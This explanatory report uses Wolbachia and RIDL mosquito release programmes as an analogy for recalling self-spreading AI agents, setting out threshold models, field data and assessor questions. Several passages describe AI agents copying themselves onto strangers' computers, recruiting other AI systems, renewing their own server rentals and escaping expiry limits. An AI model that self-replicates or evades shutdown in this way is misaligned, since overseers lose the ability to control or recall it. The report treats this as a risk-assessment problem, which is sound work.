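# Can a spreading population of AI agents be recalled? What Wolbachia and RIDL mosquito releases show

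## What recalling a release means

Public health programmes in several countries fight dengue, a viral disease, by releasing laboratory-reared mosquitoes among the wild ones. One method uses mosquitoes that carry *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside insect cells. These mosquitoes breed with the wild population, and the bacterium can persist there for years after the last release. To recall it, a city would have to remove the bacterium from wild-born mosquitoes it cannot find. Another method, RIDL (Release of Insects carrying a Dominant Lethal), uses mosquitoes with a gene that should kill their offspring. A city can recall these by stopping the releases, and the line should then die out.

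The question of whether a spreading population can be recalled also arises for AI agents. An AI agent is a model with tools and instructions that let it take actions over many steps, and those actions could include setting up more agents on other computers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), as of February 2026 AI systems had shown only in certain laboratory settings that they could keep running despite attempts to shut them down. The evidence has grown since, but nobody has followed a spreading population of agents for ten years, as people have done with mosquitoes.

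The comparison is an analogy that needs testing. It could fail at several points, since a mosquito cannot plan around an eradication campaign and an agent does not need a mate. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) uses a closely related analogy, applying the growth equations of population ecology to AI agents that break into computers and install more agents there. Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and do not intend it to make precise predictions.

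### The two mosquito programmes

*Aedes aegypti* is the main carrier of dengue. A female picks up the virus by biting an infected person and passes it on in later bites. *New Perspectives in Prevention, Control, and Treatment of Dengue Fever* (Castellar-Lopez, Gutiérrez Rodríguez et al., 2026) reports more than 12.6 million cases and more than 7,700 deaths in the 2024 epidemic in the Americas, the region's largest on record. No antiviral drug treats the disease and vaccines remain hard to get, so dengue control depends heavily on mosquito control.

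The bacterium *Wolbachia* passes from mother to offspring, and its wMel strain makes *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes worse at transmitting dengue. It spreads because eggs don't hatch when an infected male mates with an uninfected female, an effect called cytoplasmic incompatibility. The first releases of mosquitoes carrying wMel took place in 2011 in two suburbs of Cairns, Australia. *A decade of stability for wMel Wolbachia in natural Aedes aegypti populations* (Ross, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) found the strain's effects stable for up to ten years afterwards, but also notes places elsewhere where the strain dropped out or needed further releases.

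RIDL reduces the wild mosquito population. Released males mate with wild females, and the offspring inherit a lethal gene that only the antibiotic tetracycline suppresses. *Suppression of a Field Population of Aedes aegypti in Brazil* (Carvalho et al., 2015) describes the release of such males for more than a year in a suburb of Juazeiro. Compared with a neighbouring area without releases, the local population fell by 95% according to adult traps and by 81% according to egg traps.

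### Agents, weights and agent files

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) divide an agent into a language model, a harness and a scaffold. The model plans. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to it, so that the agent can plan, act, observe and start again. The scaffold adds memory, tools and access to outside services. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents that ran in February 2026, notes that agents perform actions, whereas ordinary chat assistants mostly describe them.

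The model is a very large file of learned numbers, called weights. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them as open-weight models that anyone can download and run. Two agents that share a model can behave quite differently because each has its own agent files, the small text files that hold its instructions, character and memory. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay about agents built with the open-source framework OpenClaw, puts these files at around 50 kilobytes, roughly the length of a long magazine article.

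Reid and colleagues call a running agent with its own context an instance, and many instances of one specification can run at once. So "a copy of the agent" may refer to the weights, the agent files or a running instance. Shutting down an instance deletes neither the weights nor the agent files.

### Four things "recall" can mean

When a carmaker recalls a car with bad brakes, it stops selling the model and gets the faulty cars off the road. If a product can reproduce, its descendants may remain even after sales have stopped and the original units have been removed.

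Stopping new releases is the easiest form of recall. According to the World Health Organization's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021), the effects of methods like RIDL should reverse when releases stop. Where *Wolbachia* has established itself, stopping changes very little. A developer who takes down the download link for an AI agent is in a similar position, since the copies already on other people's machines keep running.

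Disabling existing copies leaves them in place but inert. A company can do this by cutting off an agent's access to its model, which leaves the agent's files on disk with nothing to run them. Laboratory staff can do something comparable to a *Wolbachia* mosquito by feeding it tetracycline, which clears the bacterium and leaves the insect alive, but nobody can dose a wild population that way. WHO also describes a genetic approach, in which researchers working with laboratory fruit flies inactivated or eliminated certain gene drives, which are genetic elements that raise their own chance of being inherited.

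Removing descendants is harder because records of what was released don't include them. Every mosquito that the Cairns programme released in 2011 died long ago, and the carriers alive today are all descendants. Removal could be harder still with AI agents, because in Crawley and Tanaka's model a population can grow by recruiting AI systems that were already running. A recruit may share no files with the agent that recruited it, in which case a search for exact copies of the original would miss it.

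Restoring the earlier state requires more than deleting every agent, because deletion does not return the money the agents spent or make a leaked password secret again. In the mosquito case, it is unclear whether anyone would want full restoration, since the mosquitoes in Cairns before the release were good at transmitting dengue.

For a population that spreads, the meaning of "recall" worth debating is that every copy and every descendant is disabled or removed. Stopping releases achieves less than this, and restoration requires more than any recall of the copies could achieve.

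European law uses the word more narrowly. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines recall, in point 16, as any measure that aims to achieve the "return to the provider", "taking out of service" or "disabling the use" of an AI system already supplied to deployers. This clearly covers disabling existing copies, and taking a system out of service might also include deleting it. Point 17 defines stopping new releases separately, as withdrawal. Neither definition mentions restoration.

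It is unclear whether the EU AI Act's definition of recall covers copies an agent makes of itself. The Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. An agent that installs itself on a stranger's computer has no deployer in that sense, and no provider supplied that copy to anyone. A lawyer could argue that the copy is still the same system the provider once put on the market, so disabling it counts as recall. The definition also depends on what a measure aims to do, so a recall that left half the copies running would still be a recall in law.

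### Self-sustaining and self-limiting releases

Whether stopping further releases is enough to recall a population depends on the release method. WHO calls a method self-limiting if the genetic modification will not be passed on indefinitely to later generations, and self-sustaining if it spreads through the target population and stays there indefinitely. WHO expects unforeseen effects of self-sustaining methods to be harder to reverse.

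Those definitions cover genetically modified mosquitoes, so they leave out mosquitoes with *Wolbachia*, which carry a bacterium rather than an engineered gene. The European Food Safety Authority's *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines* covers both. It classes RIDL as self-limiting and the use of *Wolbachia* to modify a population as self-sustaining. It also classes a second use of *Wolbachia* as self-limiting, because people release only males. These mate with wild females and make their eggs fail, but they can't pass on the bacterium. Whether a release is self-limiting therefore depends on how the organism is used. The same is probably true of AI, since one model could run both an agent that expires on a set date and an agent that keeps renewing its own server rental.

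"Self-limiting" also doesn't specify how long a modification lasts. WHO applies the term both to sterile insects, which leave no modified offspring, and to designs that fade over many generations. A self-limiting modification is not necessarily local either, since WHO classifies spread through space separately from persistence through time. One that takes many generations to fade could travel well outside the release area first, although WHO thinks it debatable whether any current design would do this. Similarly, AI agents with a month's budget could reach a great many computers before it ran out.

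For agents, a self-sustaining release is one whose population persists or grows after its makers stop adding to it. A self-limiting release is one that its makers designed to dwindle to nothing, though the design can fail. This report uses *Wolbachia* and RIDL as comparisons because they have field results. Gene drives may seem a more natural comparison for software that pushes its own spread, but De Antoni, Iacca and colleagues (2026) point out in *PesTwin* that almost none of the newer genetic systems can yet be tested in the open field, so predictions about them come from simulation.

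### What an assessor asks

Someone who has to judge whether a release is recallable, whether in a health department or an AI company, can work through five questions.

1. *Does the population keep itself going?* Additions from within have to outpace losses. For agents that act independently, Crawley and Tanaka write this as τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ). Here N is the number of active agents, τ the average length of one attempt to add more, q the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ the average number of agents that a success adds, and μ the fraction of agents lost in the same time. The population grows when q exceeds μ/κ. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds and each success adds three agents. Then the population grows if shutdowns and exhausted budgets claim fewer than 30% of the agents per interval, and shrinks if they claim more. When agents collaborate, the chance of success can rise with their number,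 and a large group may grow where a small group of identical agents would die out.

2. *Does any built-in limit hold?* In RIDL the limit is the lethal gene. For an agent it might be an expiry date or a spending cap. What counts is leakage, the share of copies or offspring that escape the limit, taken together with how fast the escapees multiply. If each agent makes 50 copies and 3% of them slip past the limit, every agent leaves one and a half successors, and a limit that works 97% of the time has failed.

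3. *What would removal take?* Someone has to find the copies, stop them faster than they multiply, and then establish that none remain. Dormant copies make the last step difficult. Mosquito eggs can wait for weeks before they hatch (Ross and colleagues followed stored eggs over 22 weeks and found that those with wMel lost viability faster), and a count of flying adults misses all of them. A backup of an agent's files can wait much longer.

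4. *What does a copy consist of?* With mosquitoes the answer is obvious enough that biologists can go straight to removal. With agents it is not, and the answer may send the assessor back to the previous question. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reserves "self-replication" for an agent that sets up a complete working replica on other machines without human supervision, including weights, application code and the environment they run in. The agent in *Personality Self-Replicators* copies only its small text files and starts the copy running elsewhere. If that copy still depends on a company's model, the company can cut it off, whereas a replica with its own weights has no such supplier. Crawley and Tanaka count neither sort of file as a member of the population until it belongs to an active system that can help to add others.

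5. *Who can stop it?* Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the common rules that bind the agents in them. Where one organisation governs every agent, it can act on the whole system alone. Where several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, each loses that reach. On the open internet no central authority exists, and the controls depend on public infrastructure, such as circuit breakers that work across a whole network. Reid and colleagues expect these to be cheaper to build while open agent environments are still forming, and perhaps impossible to add once agent populations operate at scale. *Wolbachia* had a small version of the problem in Cairns, where it turned up in neighbouring suburbs before anyone had released it there.

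## Testing whether a population sustains itself: Wolbachia

Cairns had plenty of *Aedes aegypti* before anyone released *Wolbachia* there, so the test of whether the infection sustains itself is the share of mosquitoes that carry the bacterium, rather than the number of mosquitoes. If that share holds or rises after the last release, the infection is self-sustaining. The outcome depends largely on how common the infection is when releases stop. It tends to spread to nearly every mosquito in the area if the share is above a level biologists call the invasion threshold, and to die out if the share is below it.

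### How infection becomes an advantage

Mothers pass on *Wolbachia* very reliably, even outside the laboratory. Hoffmann, Iturbe-Ormaetxe and colleagues caught 79 infected females and raised 801 of the females' offspring, all of which carried the bacterium (*Stability of the wMel Wolbachia Infection following Invasion into Aedes aegypti Populations*, 2014). They caught nearly all the females in Gordonvale, one of the two Cairns suburbs where releases began in 2011.

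In 2019, more than eight years after the first releases, Ross and colleagues tested cytoplasmic incompatibility by crossing mosquitoes from Cairns with uninfected ones and counting how many eggs hatched.

| | Uninfected male | Male with wMel |
|---|---|---|
| **Uninfected female** | 95% hatch, offspring uninfected | None hatch |
| **Female with wMel** | 96–97% hatch, offspring infected | 96–97% hatch, offspring infected |

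So an infected female can mate safely with any male, and only uninfected females lose eggs to incompatibility. Their risk depends on the share of males that are infected. Where 5% of males carry the bacterium, an uninfected female has a one in twenty chance of mating with one and losing her eggs. Where 90% carry it, she will probably leave no offspring.

Infection also reduces females' fecundity, however common the infection is. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *Field evaluation of the establishment potential of wmelpop Wolbachia*, put the loss from wMel at around 15%. Infected females are therefore at a disadvantage until infected males become common enough that uninfected females' risk of mating with one outweighs this loss.

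### The invasion threshold

Turelli and Barton (2017), in *Deploying dengue-suppressing Wolbachia*, quantify this with a short model that goes back to Caspari and Watson (1959). Let p be the infected share of adults, equal in both sexes, and set the offspring of an uninfected pair to 1. An infected female leaves 1 − s_f offspring, where s_f is the reduction in fitness caused by infection. An uninfected female mates with an infected male with probability p and then loses a fraction s_h of her eggs, where s_h is the strength of incompatibility, so on average she leaves 1 − s_h p offspring.

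Infected females make up a share p of all females, so together they leave p(1 − s_f) infected offspring. Uninfected females leave (1 − p)(1 − s_h p) uninfected offspring. Dividing the infected offspring by the total gives the infected share in the next generation:

p′ = p(1 − s_f) / [1 − s_f p − s_h p(1 − p)]

The infected share rises whenever an infected female leaves more offspring than an uninfected one, which happens when 1 − s_f > 1 − s_h p. This simplifies to p > s_f / s_h, so the threshold is the fraction of offspring a female loses to infection divided by the strength of incompatibility.

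Suppose that infection reduces a female's offspring by a fifth (s_f = 0.2) and that incompatible matings always fail (s_h = 1). The threshold is then 0.2. An infected share of 0.15 becomes 0.12 / 0.8425, or about 0.142, after one generation. A share of 0.30 becomes 0.24 / 0.73, or about 0.329. A team that trapped mosquitoes for only a month or two could easily miss changes this small, but they compound. After eight generations, the population that started at 0.15 is down to about 0.08 and the one that started at 0.30 has passed 0.99. Turelli and Barton assume about ten mosquito generations a year near Cairns, so eight would take most of a year.

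The mosquitoes and the bacterium are identical in the two cases, so nobody could tell whether a release would last by examining a single mosquito. In the model, the threshold would disappear if infection did not reduce the mosquitoes' fitness, because s_f would be zero and even a tiny introduction would tend to grow. If the reduction exceeded the strength of incompatibility, no share would be high enough for the infection to spread. Anyone who wanted to reverse an established infection would have to push its share back below the threshold.

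The speed of a release matters for the same reason. Turelli and Barton calculate that a given number of mosquitoes is most effective when released in a short burst, because those released while the share carrying Wolbachia is still below the threshold are at a disadvantage and their line tends to die out. A programme that spread the same number over several years might fail to establish Wolbachia at all.

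The model assumes a closed, well-mixed population, separate generations and a constant loss of fitness from infection. Mosquitoes migrate into real suburbs, and Turelli and Barton used this immigration to estimate the threshold in the field. In their approximation, a steady flow of infected immigrants pushes the infected share past the threshold if these immigrants make up more than a quarter of the square of the threshold, as a share of the population, in each generation. That is 1% for a threshold of 0.2 and a little over 2% for a threshold of 0.3. With fewer immigrants, the infected share settles below half the threshold, so doubling that share gives a minimum for the threshold.

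They applied this to Pyramid Estate, a part of Gordonvale that a major highway separates from the 2011 release area. Infected mosquitoes appeared there within months. Between March 2011 and January 2015, the infected share averaged about 10.6% in tests of 2,689 mosquitoes from the estate, so the threshold had to be at least 0.21. Combining this with laboratory measurements of how much the infection harms mosquitoes and with the early course of the releases, Turelli and Barton treat 0.2 to 0.35 as the plausible range for wMel near Cairns.

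*Establishment of wMel Wolbachia in Aedes aegypti mosquitoes* (Ryan, Turley and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of mosquitoes carrying the bacterium at Pyramid Estate later rose from 10% to half by about April 2017, and was above 80% from early 2018, although nobody had ever released carriers there. Ryan and colleagues think that mosquitoes or eggs from Gordonvale were enough to establish the infection eventually. Because they sampled the estate only occasionally in the later years, nobody knows whether the rise was due to a larger influx, a season with few local mosquitoes or chance. For nearly four years the infection had looked as if it would never take hold, so an assessor who finds a low and steady share in a neighbouring area cannot safely conclude that it will stay low.

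### Why the infection spreads slowly

The same threshold applies to spread across a city. *Spatial waves of advance with bistable dynamics* (Barton and Turelli, 2011) compares biological invaders that have an advantage even when rare with those that gain one only once they are common. A few invaders of the first kind can found a new population far away. *Wolbachia* that lowers its host's fitness is of the second kind, so its long-distance travellers mostly fail to do so. An infected female carried by truck to an uninfected suburb arrives among thousands of uninfected mosquitoes, where the infection lowers her descendants' fitness without giving them any benefit.

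The infection therefore has to advance street by street. Infected mosquitoes cross from an area where nearly all are infected into the next, until the infected share there passes the threshold and that area starts to supply the one beyond it. When incompatible matings always fail, Turelli and Barton's simplest formula for the speed of this front is c = σ(½ − p̂), where c is the distance gained per generation, σ measures how far mosquitoes disperse in a generation, and p̂ is the threshold. With σ at 100 metres, the front moves 30 metres per generation at a threshold of 0.2 and 15 metres at a threshold of 0.35, or roughly 150 to 300 metres a year. At a threshold of about one half the front stops, and at a higher one it moves backwards.

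A natural *Wolbachia* infection in the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* spread through California and eastern Australia at about 100 kilometres a year, several hundred times faster than *Wolbachia* spreads in *Aedes aegypti*. Turelli and Barton estimate that the flies disperse at most five to ten times as far as the mosquitoes, which is too little to explain the difference. They argue that the fruit fly infection probably has no threshold, so the few insects that people carry long distances can start new outbreaks.

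In *Local introduction and heterogeneous spatial spread of dengue-suppressing Wolbachia*, Schmidt, Barton and colleagues (2017) tested the predictions inside Cairns. Staff released mosquitoes with wMel in three neighbourhoods between January and April 2013, and the team then trapped mosquitoes in and around those neighbourhoods for two years. The infection advanced about 186 metres a year from Edge Hill/Whitfield, where the release area was 0.97 square kilometres, and about 110 metres a year from Parramatta Park, where it was 0.52 square kilometres. In about eighteen months after the first dry season, the area where at least half of the mosquitoes were infected grew from 1.3 to 2.2 square kilometres around Edge Hill/Whitfield, and from 0.65 to 1.17 around Parramatta Park.

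These speeds are near the bottom of the predicted range or below it. Schmidt and colleagues can explain the gap by assuming longer mosquito generations, a higher threshold, or a dispersal pattern in which most mosquitoes stay close to where they started and a few go far. Any of these would be enough, and none has been measured well in Cairns, so the results support the general model more than particular parameter values. The data do establish that the front moves roughly one or two hundred metres a year, which gives a health department time to notice it.

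Small releases can also fail because uninfected mosquitoes keep flying in across the boundary, and a smaller area has a larger fraction of its land near the boundary. If the area is too small, immigration pulls the infected share back below the threshold everywhere. Turelli and Barton estimate the minimum area at about 0.13 square kilometres for a threshold of 0.2 and at two to four times that for a threshold of 0.35, depending on the model's details.

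The third neighbourhood in the 2013 trial, Westcourt, covered only 0.11 square kilometres. The infected share of its mosquitoes rose as fast as in the other two neighbourhoods, then dropped below 70% within months and fluctuated. By the second wet season, the area where at least 80% of mosquitoes were infected had shrunk to about half its peak. Schmidt and colleagues describe a slow collapse, as theory predicts for a site just under the minimum size. In the longer record of Ryan and colleagues, however, the infection eventually established itself in Westcourt with no further releases inside the site. This is weak evidence against a minimum size, because the programme began releases in an adjoining area in September 2015. Once the mosquitoes there were infected too, those flying into Westcourt no longer diluted the infection.

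Obstacles can also stop a front. Barton and Turelli show that a local drop in migration can stop it, as can a higher density of mosquitoes ahead, because a crowded area sends out more uninfected migrants than it receives infected ones. In Parramatta Park, the infection reached Mulgrave Road, a main road to the south, in the first season. Infected mosquitoes crossed the road but made up no more than 30% of the mosquitoes on the far side throughout the study. Pyramid Estate also lay behind a highway, which delayed the infection by years but did not keep it out.

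### The record in northern Queensland

At Gordonvale and Yorkeys Knob, the two original suburbs, staff released adult mosquitoes at about one house in three, once a week for ten weeks from January 2011. Ryan and colleagues report that, with no further releases, the share of mosquitoes infected with Wolbachia averaged 95.4% in Gordonvale and 94.7% in Yorkeys Knob over more than eight years.

Later releases covered most of the places in the region with a history of dengue. They lasted between 2 and 22 weeks, with an average of 11. Staff ended the two-week release, in part of northern Cairns, early because mosquitoes from nearby areas had already brought the infected share above 90%. Across the 62 release areas in the main analysis, the median infected share was 82% by week 12 and 92% by week 22. Weekly medians then fluctuated between 66% and 95% for the rest of the first year and stayed above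 80% after that.

*Wolbachia* also spread to areas where the programme had released no mosquitoes. Ryan and colleagues monitored five such areas, including Pyramid Estate, with 3,261 households in total, and the infection established itself in all five. The programme welcomes this because it could save money in future by leaving gaps for the infection to fill. But it would make a recall harder, because a map of release sites would understate the area to search.

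Ross and colleagues sampled the city independently with egg traps. In every suburb that had received releases, more than 96% of mosquitoes were infected in 2016 and more than 93% in 2018.

Neither suburb from 2011 has ever settled at 100%. In Yorkeys Knob the infected share fell to 80% in one sample of 71 mosquitoes in December 2012 before it recovered. Hoffmann and colleagues considered whether some infected mothers were producing uninfected young, but the 801 infected offspring make that unlikely, at least in Gordonvale, where almost all of the mothers came from. They think immigration is more likely. One trap beside the road into Yorkeys Knob caught 16 mosquitoes, 13 of them uninfected, as you would expect if mosquitoes were arriving with the traffic. In Edge Hill/Whitfield, the share fell from 96% to 84% in the second wet season. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that, besides immigration,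 dormant uninfected eggs may have hatched when the rains came.

Evolution could still have stopped the infection from persisting for a decade. Mosquitoes might have become resistant to the bacterium's effects, or the bacterium might have lost its ability to cause incompatibility. Weaker incompatibility would raise the threshold, although it would fall if the bacterium did less harm to its host's fitness. Something like the latter change has happened in *Drosophila simulans*, where a natural *Wolbachia* infection went from harming its host's fitness to improving it.

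To look for such changes, Ross and colleagues sequenced *Wolbachia* from mosquitoes preserved in 2010, before the releases, and from mosquitoes caught in the two original suburbs in 2020. The sequences were the same apart from a few positions that varied within samples. The amount of the bacterium in each larva did not clearly differ between suburbs where the infection had been present for one year and those where it had been present for seven. When males from either original suburb mated with uninfected females, all the eggs still failed to hatch.

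The evidence on the fitness cost is less clear. In 2013, Hoffmann and colleagues found that infected females from the two suburbs laid significantly fewer eggs than uninfected ones. In a larger comparison in 2018, Ross and colleagues found no significant effect on egg numbers. The difference between these results doesn't show that the cost has disappeared, because the studies used different mosquito colonies and the earlier one had only about ten females in each group. Infected eggs also survive for less time in storage, which is a drawback in a place with a long dry season. Ross and colleagues found that this effect was much the same in mosquitoes from the field and in those kept for years in a laboratory, so a decade in the wild does not seem to have removed it.

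### Releases that fell back

The Cairns programme itself had one failure. In 2014 staff put out eggs for nine weeks in part of the suburb of Bungalow, and the infected share of trapped mosquitoes reached 50%, well above any plausible threshold for wMel. Yet after week 30 the share was below 10%. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the infection had never really passed the threshold. The site covered only 0.12 square kilometres, about the size of Westcourt, so uninfected mosquitoes flying in probably contributed to the failure. A second round of releases, which began in week 62 and lasted 16 weeks, succeeded.

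The 50% figure may also have been misleading. While releases continue, traps catch the released mosquitoes along with those born locally, so the infected share looks higher than it is in the breeding population. This problem is worst when a programme has to decide whether it can stop releases. For this stage, Nguyen and colleagues recommend egg traps, which take more work but sample the next generation.

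Nguyen and colleagues encountered the problem on a larger scale with another strain, wMelPop. It blocks dengue more strongly than wMel does and shortens the mosquito's life, which also reduces transmission. It had already taken over mosquito populations in large outdoor cages. They then released mosquitoes carrying it in two Australian communities, Babinda and Machans Beach, and in Tri Nguyen, a village on an island off central Vietnam.

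In Babinda, the share of mosquitoes carrying Wolbachia reached 70–90% during 15 weeks of releases that began in January 2012, but was below 10% by week 41. In Tri Nguyen, after a three-month campaign to clear larvae from water containers, residents placed pupae at every house for 23 weeks. The share reached nearly 90% but was under 20% about 20 weeks after the last release. In Machans Beach, it passed 80%, fell to about 30% when releases stopped, climbed above 90% after another round of releases, mostly of males, and fell again to about 40%. The decline was slower there, and some infection lingered into early 2013, mainly where there were few mosquitoes.

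The most likely reason is that the infection harms the mosquitoes. Dried eggs with wMelPop lose viability quickly, while eggs with wMel lose only a little even over several months. Nguyen and colleagues cite estimates that put the threshold for wMelPop at about 40% in the wet season and at 80% or even 90% in the dry season. The decline can be abrupt. In the model above, if all the disadvantages are combined into a single fitness reduction of 0.85 and incompatibility is complete, an infected share of 0.80 falls to 0.75, then 0.64, 0.43 and 0.17 in four generations.

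But the dry season cannot be the whole explanation, because rain continued after the releases ended in both Babinda and Tri Nguyen. If 80% of the mosquitoes had really been infected, that share should have grown, since the wet-season threshold was 40%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that uninfected mosquitoes were flying in, and that many of the infected ones in the traps had come straight from the laboratory. Both explanations are reasonable, but the trial could not measure how much each contributed.

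Later releases at the same three sites make it more convincing that wMelPop failed because it harms the mosquitoes that carry it. The programme returned with wMel and stopped releasing when only 60–70% of trapped mosquitoes were infected, a lower share than wMelPop had reached. The infection still rose to near 100%. The comparison is imperfect because the two strains were released in different years, and Nguyen and colleagues report lasting stability only for the Australian sites. But it is hard to see what else would make a lower starting share succeed where a higher one had failed three times.

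The makers of wMelPop intended it to sustain itself after release. In practice, they recalled most of it by stopping the releases, although the reported shares fell to below 10% or 20%, not to zero. The reverse mistake is also possible, if a release that everyone expects to fade exceeds its threshold. In either case, high counts during the releases are poor evidence of whether the population will sustain itself, and the cage results were no better. The useful evidence came from watching the population after the releases stopped. That is an awkward test for a population that might need to be recalled, because the result comes only after the release. It is also unclear whether AI agents have a comparable threshold.

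Elsewhere the record for wMel is mixed. *Improving Wolbachia-based control programs in urban settings* notes that the strain did not fully establish itself in Medellín, Colombia. It also failed in Tubiacanga, Brazil, and Ross and colleagues think one reason was that the released mosquitoes lacked the insecticide resistance that local ones had evolved. The bacterium did not cause this weakness, but it would still count as part of the infection's disadvantage, because the infection travels only in its hosts and household insecticide killed infected mosquitoes first. Cairns, where people use little insecticide, did not have this problem.

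In some other places the infection has stayed at an intermediate level for long periods. The simple model has no stable intermediate state, so it must leave out something that affects these populations, such as steady immigration or seasonal changes in how much the infection harms the mosquitoes.

Heat is one possible cause. Ross and colleagues attribute seasonal swings in the infected share to high temperatures in the water where larvae develop, and they note that the environment can affect both inheritance and incompatibility. A hot spell could therefore lower the infected share, because infected mothers would have some uninfected young, and also raise the threshold by weakening incompatibility. If infection reduces fitness by 20%, the threshold doubles from 20% to 40% when incompatible matings fail only half the time. A population near 95% infected can absorb such a shock and recover when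 the weather cools, but one at 45% may not. This is an inference from the model, and a seasonal swing is much weaker evidence than a heatwave eliminating an established infection would be. Still, it is a reason to doubt that the infection would stay as stable in a hotter city as it has for ten years in Cairns.

### When the bacterium persists and dengue returns

A released population can sustain itself but stop doing what people released it to do. Until recently, the Wolbachia releases in Queensland seemed both to sustain themselves and to suppress dengue. Ryan and colleagues compared dengue notifications before and after the releases in Cairns and nearby districts and estimated a 96% reduction in incidence (95% confidence interval 84% to 99%). *Scaled deployment of Wolbachia to protect the community from dengue* describes how wMel established itself across 66 square kilometres of Townsville,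 a larger city to the south, in four stages over 28 months. Local dengue outbreaks used to occur there almost every year, but between the releases and late 2024 the only local transmission was a pair of cases on adjacent properties in 2020.

Then, between December 2024 and April 2025, sixteen people in two inner suburbs caught dengue locally. *Locally Acquired Dengue in Townsville, Australia, 2024–2025* (Thompson, Lyons and colleagues, 2026) describes the investigation carried out for the public health unit. Six of the last ten patients had lived in or visited one house, and three more lived next door to it. Virus sequences from four patients in the two suburbs were almost identical, so a single strain had probably been passing between mosquitoes and people for months.

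*Wolbachia* was still widespread in those suburbs. Of the 131 *Aedes aegypti* that the unit trapped there in December and January, 126 (about 96%) carried wMel. The average across Townsville since the releases began has been 93%.

Thompson and colleagues offer several explanations, none of which they could confirm. Rainfall was far above the median, and more standing water means more mosquitoes. Transmission depends partly on the number of uninfected mosquitoes, which can rise even if the infected share stays the same. For example, if 4% of mosquitoes remain uninfected, a wet season that triples the population from 10,000 to 30,000 raises the number of uninfected mosquitoes from 400 to 1,200. The unit did not know the actual numbers, and it trapped before most of the cases occurred. People may also have become less careful, because there had been fewer public campaigns about dengue in years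 with few cases. Heat was an unlikely cause, because temperatures that season were not above average.

A more troubling possibility is that infected mosquitoes now block the virus less well than they did when the releases began. The investigation could not test this because it measured whether mosquitoes carried *Wolbachia*, but not how much each one held or how readily they transmitted dengue. Thompson and colleagues call for studies of both, and of genetic change in the local mosquitoes since the releases.

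Sixteen cases in one wet season do not show that the protection has gone. The last large outbreak before the programme, in 2014, produced 47 cases in Townsville and the nearby town of Charters Towers, and the programme has probably prevented others since. But a survey that finds 96% infection shows only that the bacterium is still there. The threshold model includes the harm to the mosquito and the strength of incompatibility but not dengue, so it gives no reason to expect the infection to fade if its benefit did. A city could be left with a mosquito population that no longer protected anyone and was as hard to remove as before.

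## Testing whether a built-in limit holds: RIDL

The designers of RIDL wanted a mosquito that could not become permanent in this way. Its lethal gene should disappear soon after the last release. That depends on how many of the released males' offspring survive and what the survivors pass on. Most of the field evidence comes from OX513A, a strain that the British company Oxitec developed.

### How the lethal gene works

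Phuc, Andreasen and colleagues (2007), in *Late-acting dominant lethal genetic systems and mosquito control*, describe making the strain by inserting a gene for a protein called tTAV. The protein attaches to DNA beside its own gene and makes the cell read that gene more often. The cell then produces more tTAV, which increases production further, until the protein reaches toxic levels and the insect dies.

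Tetracycline interrupts this loop by binding to tTAV, which can then no longer attach to the DNA. Factory staff therefore add an antibiotic of the tetracycline family to the larvae's water, so insects with two copies of the gene survive to breed. Larvae in the wild normally don't get the antibiotic.

Released males have two copies of the gene, so all their offspring inherit one, and one is enough to kill. *El fallido lanzamiento de los mosquitos transgénicos de Oxitec*, which is critical of the company, objects that Oxitec often calls these males "sterile". The objection is fair, because the males father larvae that hatch and grow, and a few of those larvae become adults. A second inserted gene makes carriers fluoresce red under a suitable microscope, so field staff can hatch eggs from traps and count the offspring of released males.

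Phuc and colleagues chose a gene that kills late in development. The older sterile insect technique uses radiation to damage the males' sperm, and the young die as embryos. That works poorly against *Aedes aegypti*, whose larvae compete for food in small containers. If half the embryos die, the remaining larvae have more to eat and more of them survive. Larvae with the RIDL gene eat their share before they die, mostly as they turn into pupae. In the team's model, a programme that killed embryos needed between 27% and 540% more males to eliminate a population than one that killed at this later stage.

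Without tetracycline, 3–4% of carriers survived from the first larval stage to adulthood in the laboratory, compared with 86–88% of larvae without the gene. With tetracycline, the two groups survived equally well. Phuc and colleagues modelled the effect of these survivors and found that they made little difference to how well releases suppress a population. That is good enough for mosquito control, but a recall is more demanding because even a few survivors matter if they breed.

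### How fast the gene should disappear

Let s be the survival of carriers relative to larvae without the gene. In the laboratory figures, s is between about 0.03 and 0.05. Suppose releases have stopped, 10% of larvae carry one copy of the gene, and s is 0.04. Carriers then make up about 0.4% of the next adults. Nearly all of them mate with non-carriers, and since either parent could be the carrier, about 0.8% of the new larvae have one carrier parent. Half of those inherit the gene, so about 0.4% of the new larvae are carriers.

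Each further generation multiplies the share by s again, so after n generations a small starting share c is roughly c × sⁿ. A share of 10% falls to 0.4% after one generation and to 0.016%, or about one larva in 6,000, after two. At ten generations a year, the rate Turelli and Barton assume for Cairns, two generations take between two and three months. If surviving carriers are also weaker or less fertile than other adults, the gene disappears sooner.

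The calculation assumes that survivors live by chance and still carry a working lethal gene, which will kill about 96% of the young that inherit it. A mutation that disabled the gene would be more serious, because descendants that inherited the disabled gene would survive too. Similarly, an expiry rule in software would have to pass intact to every copy.

Carriers can increase in number even as their share of the population falls. In a stable population, each adult leaves one adult successor on average, so a carrier leaves about 0.04. For carriers to increase, other mosquitoes would have to multiply more than 25-fold in a generation (1 divided by 0.04), and mosquitoes in a crowded suburb multiply far more slowly than that. The agent in the earlier example, which makes 50 copies of itself with 3% leakage, exceeds its equivalent threshold of about 33 copies (1 divided by 0.03).

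Oxitec designed its later strain, OX5034, to disappear more slowly. *New self-sexing Aedes aegypti strain eliminates barriers to scalable and sustainable vector* (Spinner, Barnes and colleagues, 2022), written entirely by Oxitec staff, describes how they joined the tTAV gene to part of *doublesex*. Male and female cells process *doublesex* differently, so only females make the lethal protein. Daughters of a released male die as young larvae, while his sons grow up and pass the gene to half of their own young.

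In each generation, about half of the gene copies are in females and die with them, so the carrier share roughly halves. A share that starts at 10% takes ten generations, or about a year, to fall below the 0.016% that OX513A should reach in two generations.

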